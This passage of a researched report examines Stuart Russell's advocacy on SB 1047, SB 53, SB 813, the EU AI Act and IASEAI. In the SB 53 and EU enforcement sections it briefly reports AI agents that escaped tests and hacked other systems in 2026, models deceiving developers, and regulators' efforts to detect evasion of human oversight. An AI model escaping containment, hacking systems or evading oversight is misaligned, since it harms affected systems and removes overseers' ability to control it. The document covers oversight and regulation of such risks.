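Before those changes, Russell had signed a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the two leaders of the legislature, Mike McGuire and Robert Rivas. He signed it with Yoshua Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning; and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. In the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that companies would not need a license or anyone's permission to train or release a model. Companies would assess their own risks and would not face strict liability, which would make them liable for a catastrophe even if they had taken care.

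As that list shows, Russell was settling for much less than he had asked of the Senate. SB 1047 would also have required the attorney general to prove in court that a developer had not taken reasonable care. The court could consider how the developer's protocol compared with those of its rivals, so a company that was no worse than the others would have had a fairly good defence even if the whole industry was careless. Russell had wanted the standard to be based on the public's needs.

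Some investors had dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction scenarios". The signatories admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought catastrophe could come within years. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument works for liability, since nobody pays damages for a disaster that never happens, but it is weaker for audits and safety protocols, which cost money every year whether or not the danger is real.

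Opponents also said that the bill would slow innovation and drive startups out of the state. The signatories replied that few startups could spend $100 million on a model, and that moving would not help because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. They considered the bill less restrictive than the rules in Europe and China, and thought it would help the industry by restoring public confidence. They added that large developers had already promised to do much of what it required. If so, the bill would have changed little for those companies unless they were likely to break their promises. The signatories thought the companies might do so, given their "massive incentives to do otherwise", and cited Boeing as an example of the results of letting a company police itself.

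They would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was gridlocked, and the Supreme Court had just ended Chevron deference, the practice by which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. California had led on green energy and consumer privacy, they wrote, and could do so again. The court's decision would also weaken the kind of rule-writing federal agency Russell wanted.

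### The case against the bill

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. The same model can plan a holiday or help plan an attack, and he thought the law should deal with the attack. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) called the bill's requirements "security theater" that would raise costs without making anyone safer. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...* (Li, 2024) that no developer can predict every use of a model, so developers will become defensive if the law holds them liable for other people's misuse. She also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

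Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied that society already makes the manufacturers of cars and electrical appliances responsible for safety. The bill would also have required only reasonable care against a short list of catastrophes, which is much less demanding than foreseeing every use. Ng's principle works well for AI in hiring or medicine, where the danger depends on the setting and an employer or hospital can be held responsible, but it works badly for catastrophes. Someone planning a biological attack is already breaking the law, and an autonomous agent may do damage that no user asked for, which is the case Russell's behavioural red lines are meant for. Other bills could deal with bias and deepfakes, and Newsom signed more than a dozen on specific AI risks that September.

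Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify, had more reason to worry. Li said a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate them and the universities that rely on their work, because nobody would build on a program that its author might delete. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) warned that developers might be unable to meet the requirements for models that other people keep changing, and that this would hurt small businesses that use open models to compete with larger rivals.

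Li was wrong about the kill switch, at least in the final bill, where the shutdown duty covered only models "controlled by a developer". Bengio said that the exception was there so that open-source developers could comply. Li also acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but feared that better-funded ones might not. The Chamber had a point, though, because the ban on releasing dangerous models also took account of many modified copies, and developers had to explain how they tested for modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If safety training is as easy to strip from open models as Russell believes, a developer could hardly have published a really dangerous one under SB 1047. Bengio more or less accepted this, writing that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

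The third complaint was that the federal government, not California, should regulate AI safety. The Chamber called the bill premature and warned of a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter that stressed the company's support for federal regulation. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wanted a federal framework based on empirical data, a position she repeated in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024). Companies do have an interest in a single national definition of a dangerous model, and the federal AI Safety Institute was already working on guidance.

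Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS reported in *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would, and so far it has not.

Some of the opponents had money at stake. TIME noted that Li's startup had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning hard against the bill. Wiener's office, meanwhile, had helped arrange Bengio's article in support of the bill.

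### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the online encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the opponents' broadest claims. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a state law might well be warranted if Congress did not act. But he objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that they were strict for even "the most basic functions" of a large system. He also thought the bill lacked a sufficient basis in evidence and might give the public a false sense of security by covering only the most expensive models, since "smaller, specialized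 models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous."

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough. Those objections are consistent if Newsom, like Ng, wanted to regulate AI by how it is used. Newsom's demand for evidence is less convincing, because the bill would have produced evidence by requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic risks and keep the results.

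Newsom was right that cost is a poor measure of danger. A model trained on biological data for a few million dollars might be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a chatbot that cost a hundred times as much. The bill could not have adapted to this, because it let the state change the computing threshold from 2027 but not lower the $100 million minimum. Even so, the danger from small models was a reason to extend the bill to them rather than to leave large ones unregulated.

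Newsom weakened his argument further by signing SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. It drops the minimum cost, but it covers only models with broad training data that can do a wide range of tasks, so it leaves out specialised models. Its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature conceded in the text that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

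Russell does not seem to have commented publicly on the veto. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) quoted the August letter's description of the bill as "remarkably light-touch".

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose workable rules. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. They reported in June 2025 and recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". Wiener drew on their report for SB 53.

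SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which SB 1047 had not specifically required. SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections, incident reporting and enforcement by the attorney general. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the Board of Frontier Models. An early version of SB 53 required annual audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

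SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, instead of the 72 hours SB 1047 would have allowed, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also covers fewer incidents. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any critical failure of their controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, they must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody, although they must also report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems in 2026 might not have met either condition.

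Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a deployed system. This is slightly overstated, because a company must keep any promise to reduce such risks that it makes in its framework, though it writes those promises itself. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) valued the law mainly for the evidence it would generate.

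Russell still urged Newsom to sign SB 53 and applauded the legislature for its "thoughtful" approach, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. He had called a much stronger bill the bare minimum a year earlier, so he presumably regarded SB 53 as better than nothing.

### SB 813

In April 2025 Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and others signed an open letter supporting a different kind of bill, SB 813. They argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts should write the safety standards. Fathom (2025), the organisation sponsoring the bill, published the letter.

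Under successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private certifying bodies for three years at a time. Each body would have had to present a plan for controlling dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. A developer could choose to have its model certified, and the body could withdraw the certificate if the model no longer met its requirements. In return, if a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

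This fits poorly with what Russell told the Senate. SB 813 was voluntary and would have made negligence harder for injured people to prove, and developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier. But the bill might have brought in expertise that a government agency would struggle to afford, and losing a certificate would have been a mild form of recall. The signatories said they might disagree about what else was needed, so Russell's signature does not show that he had given up on compulsory rules.

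Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after legislators had removed its central bargain. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit no longer creates a presumption in the developer's favour. Business groups had objected to compulsory audits because AI auditors had no common standards and hardly existed as a profession, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and the new law at least answers that objection.

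| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) | SB 813 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before release | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Every year | No | Voluntary |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | None |

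### Was the veto a mistake "within a year"?

The August letter predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look even more clearly mistaken "within a year", once more capable systems came out. The best early support came from Newsom's own experts, who reported in June 2025, ten months after the letter, that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their draft that March. Li, the bill's best-known academic opponent, helped lead the group, which gives their finding more weight. But the experts endorsed no particular bill, and evidence that a risk is growing does not show that SB 1047 would have reduced it. The bill's audits and its fines for harmful violations would not have started until January 2026, so a year was too short for a fair test.

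Two years later, the prediction looks better. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here", according to the Assembly committee. He wanted mandatory outside testing and a power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, which goes further than SB 1047. OpenAI, which had told California to leave the matter to the federal government, publicly supported an Illinois bill that requires annual audits. In September, Newsom himself said that AI demanded "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

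It is harder to say what SB 1047 would have prevented. The agents escaped in 2026 even though large developers already had a legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework, so a similar protocol under SB 1047 might have done no better. The clearest loss from the veto is the audits. Outsiders would have been checking the largest developers every year from 2026, whereas California has until 2028 just to decide who is qualified to do it.

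## What has Russell done on the EU AI Act and through IASEAI?

In 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047, the European Union adopted a much broader law, the AI Act. Russell had worked on it from early on. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had given "extensive analysis" to the team drafting it, advised members of the European Parliament and spoken several times in committees. He didn't say what he had recommended, so his testimony doesn't show whether he influenced particular clauses. But his requests to the Senate were specific enough to compare with the final law.

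### The definition of AI

Russell did name one subject on which he had advised officials from the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies: the definition of AI. The definition determines who has to obey the rest of the law. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, a commentary from Ng's DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that a definition that is too broad burdens harmless software, while one that is too narrow leaves openings for abuse. An algorithm for finding the shortest path was once at the forefront of AI, but many programmers now consider it an ordinary part of a navigation app.

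The final Act's definition of AI closely follows one that the OECD revised in November 2023. The OECD's earlier version covered machines that work towards "human-defined objectives", while the new one refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". This closed a gap that Russell's testimony had exposed. He thought a language model trained on human writing might pick up goals that nobody had given it. Under the old wording, a company could have argued that the law didn't cover such a model. Russell may well have influenced the change, though he was one of many experts advising the OECD.

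### What the Act requires

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use, such as hiring or policing, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compared the attempt to include such models to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the final text, which the Council approved in May 2024, as a compromise.

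The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce any systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble lists self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks. The law therefore covers two of Russell's red lines, but it requires companies to manage them as risks rather than banning them outright.

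| What Russell asked the Senate for | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|
| Licences for providers | None, but providers must notify the Commission of models above the computing threshold |
| A right to know that one is dealing with a machine | Yes, unless it is obvious, with an exception for some police work |
| Labels on machine-generated content | Yes |
| A list of unacceptable behaviours by AI systems | No, but it bans certain uses, such as social scoring |
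| Recall of dangerous systems | Yes, the Commission can demand it |
| A working means of shutdown | Only for high-risk systems, which human overseers must be able to stop |
| A ban on algorithms that can decide to kill | No, the Act does not cover military systems |

The biggest omission is a requirement for prior approval. A company assesses its own general-purpose model and can release it without waiting for the Commission to agree. By Russell's standard this is the wrong order, because the public is exposed to the model before any official has looked at the evidence.

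The final Act also leaves social media recommender algorithms off its "high risk" list. Russell had welcomed a 2023 vote by the European Parliament to include them. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers study data from the largest platforms, which Russell had also wanted.

He has criticised some of the Act's wording too. The Act requires companies to train high-risk systems on "representative" data, and Russell had told the senators that regulators needed to define that word precisely. "I don't think anyone knows what that means," he said in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of a webinar. He also accused technology companies of publicly asking for regulation while their lobbyists tried to "eviscerate" the Act. Two months earlier the Commission had proposed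 delaying the rules for high-risk systems by more than a year. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the Commission also proposed it because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

### Enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

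The Commission has also hired some of the experts Russell thought a regulator would need. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had quietly brought in outside specialists, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to help its staff spot signs that a model might evade human oversight.

The Act may soon face its first big test. According to a Bloomberg story relayed by Reuters, the Commission plans to open formal investigations, possibly in December 2026, of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from tests. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a company has fewer duties for a dangerous model in its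 laboratory than for a less dangerous one that it sells.

### The address in Brussels

On 23 February 2026 Russell told members of the European Parliament that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". He said history might record this as "the biggest moral failure of government that ever occurred". Both quotations come from *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, an account by PauseAI, a campaign group whose chief executive, Maxime Fournes, spoke at the same meeting.

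Russell said most experts think that building superintelligence would carry a 10% to 50% chance of human extinction. "Most" is probably an overstatement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The survey asked about advanced AI in general rather than superintelligence, so the comparison is rough.

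The members who spoke were sympathetic. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, agreed that loss of control was a real threat, and Saskia Bricmont saw growing momentum towards a moratorium. But members who attend a meeting with PauseAI are not representative of the 720-member Parliament.

Fournes wanted a pause in the development of superintelligence and complained that the Act was not designed for the race to build it. He pointed out that the EU has leverage because makers of advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Russell has tended to ask for certification before release rather than a pause. InternetUA reported that in September 2026 he criticised Amodei's plan to slow AI down the way a safety car slows a motor race. A pause and a certification requirement may not differ much in practice, since no company can yet pass the kind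 of test Russell has in mind.

### Why Russell founded an association

Three days before the Brussels meeting, Russell spoke in New Delhi for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The day after the Brussels meeting, he was in Paris for the association's conference.

Russell already had access to officials through his roles in other bodies, but none of these bodies existed to speak for researchers. In 2023 he co-chaired an OECD expert group on the future of AI and a World Economic Forum council. He also sat on a UNESCO group that helps states turn its recommendation on AI ethics into law, and represented the United States on a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. His OECD profile, *Stuart Russell*, lists a December 2024 article urging governments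 to consider AI's medium- and long-term implications. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety research, lists him as a member of its steering committee.

IASEAI was meant to do that. Russell chaired a steering committee that first met in May 2024, when the cooperation between governments that had begun at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety was stalling. The association incorporated as a nonprofit that November, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined it. It wants AI systems to be "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", and the word "guaranteed" reflects Russell's view about the burden of proof.

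Russell is IASEAI's president pro tempore. The interim executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also runs Russell's research centre at Berkeley. A council develops the association's policies and guides its work on community, research, policy and education. IASEAI has more than 2,000 members and, by January 2026, had 136 affiliated organisations. They include ICT4Peace, which works on technology and conflict, and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

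IASEAI is modeled on professional associations like those for doctors. The American Medical Association forbids its members to take part in executions, and IASEAI has considered a similar binding principle on lethal autonomous weapons. Such a rule could give an engineer a respectable reason to refuse to work on such weapons. It would have little force otherwise, because nobody needs IASEAI's approval to write software and an expelled member could keep working.

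### Safety and ethics

The association's name refers to both AI safety and AI ethics, two fields whose researchers have often been at odds. People in AI ethics mostly study present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance. Some think talk of extinction exaggerates what the technology can do and distracts governments from people companies are already hurting. Many people in AI safety think a catastrophe would be far worse than those harms and that governments have little time to prevent one. The two groups compete for the same legislators' attention and often for the same money.

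Russell has persuaded prominent people from both groups to take part. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face co-wrote the paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", a view Russell had presented to the Senate as one side of an unsettled dispute. She now sits on IASEAI's community committee with Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM. As IASEAI's president, Russell also signed a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former political leaders. Yoshua Bengio signed it too, as did Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, who are known for work on AI's social effects.

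The association's policy priorities for 2026 show how it tries to hold the groups together. Its list includes:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine
- privacy for conversations with AI systems
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
- behavioural red lines, with proof of compliance before release
- rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent on them

People worried about extinction and people worried about children could both support the whole list, because each item limits what companies may release. They would find it harder to agree on how to divide a research budget or whether to stop the development of superintelligence. Russell's speeches, including the Brussels address, emphasize catastrophe, so outsiders may get a narrower impression of IASEAI than its council intends.

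### Two conferences in Paris

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Anca Dragan, who led safety work at Google DeepMind. The association closed the meeting with a ten-point call to action, which recommended global cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. These recommendations closely match three of the five headings in Russell's Senate testimony.

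Governments met in the same city the following Monday for the AI Action Summit. Their statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), emphasised the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals, but contained no binding safety standards. The United States and Britain still declined to sign it, and Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI.

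The conference could hardly have changed a text that diplomats had been negotiating for weeks, with only a weekend in between. An attendee made a more serious criticism in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), writing that the meeting had mostly brought together people already committed to AI safety and that they needed to engage sceptics who worry about competitiveness and national security.

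The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters. It attracted more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Russell asked the audience to imagine that the world had set tests for advanced AI and that the systems had begun to fail them all. He called what was happening "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

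Besides his speech, the programme included a workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?", announced in Werner's (2026) *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*, and a panel on human rights, described in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain papers on protecting privacy in language models and on which chores people want robots to do. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-wrote the one on chores. Another paper proposes an international agreement that might postpone superintelligence for decades.

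IASEAI attracts researchers who disagree with Russell, but it has not yet persuaded reluctant governments. At the New Delhi summit, days before IASEAI's second conference, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

### Who pays for it

IASEAI refuses corporate gifts, which protects it from the charge that AI companies pay for its opinions. Its best-documented funder is the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence that Russell signed. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million, and its notice of the same title (2026) lists another $1.95 million.

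IASEAI refuses corporate money but still depends on one donor with strong views. The grants are for general support, so they aren't tied to a particular campaign, and Russell held his opinions long before IASEAI existed. The greater risk is that the association would hesitate to oppose the institute even if its members wanted to. Membership fees could not easily replace the grants. If 2,000 members each paid $100 a year, the total would be $200,000, about a tenth of the latest grant.

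### Liability and standards

At the January 2026 webinar, Russell made a case for liability that was largely missing from his Senate testimony. He argued that if companies had to pay for the harm their systems caused, they would need insurance, and insurers would insist on safety measures. He gave the example of domestic electricity, which caused so many fires that American insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to test appliances. The testing made people more willing to have electricity at home.

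His other example was the Boeing 737 Max, whose two crashes killed 346 people and, by his estimate, cost about $80 billion. The example partly undercuts his argument, because Boeing was already liable for crashes and cut corners anyway. It is better evidence for independent inspection. Insurers also need past losses to set prices. They had many electrical fires to work from, but they have no record of catastrophes caused by AI, and no company could pay for one.

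The EU is about to test part of the idea. From 9 December 2026, a new product liability directive will treat software, including AI, as a product, and people injured by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI in other cases.

Russell also suggested figures for acceptable risk, which his earlier proposals for red lines had lacked. He said a system that impersonated a human once a month might be tolerable, but the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year. These figures were illustrations rather than a draft standard, and nobody can yet calculate such a probability for a language model. Russell compared AI companies to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aircraft, and tells regulators it can't guarantee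 anything because it doesn't know how the birds work.

IASEAI is also seeking formal liaison status with ISO, the international standards organisation. This could matter more in Europe than a conference, because companies that follow the EU's official technical standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act, and European standards bodies often adopt ISO's work. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings, but few university researchers can attend them without an organisation's support.
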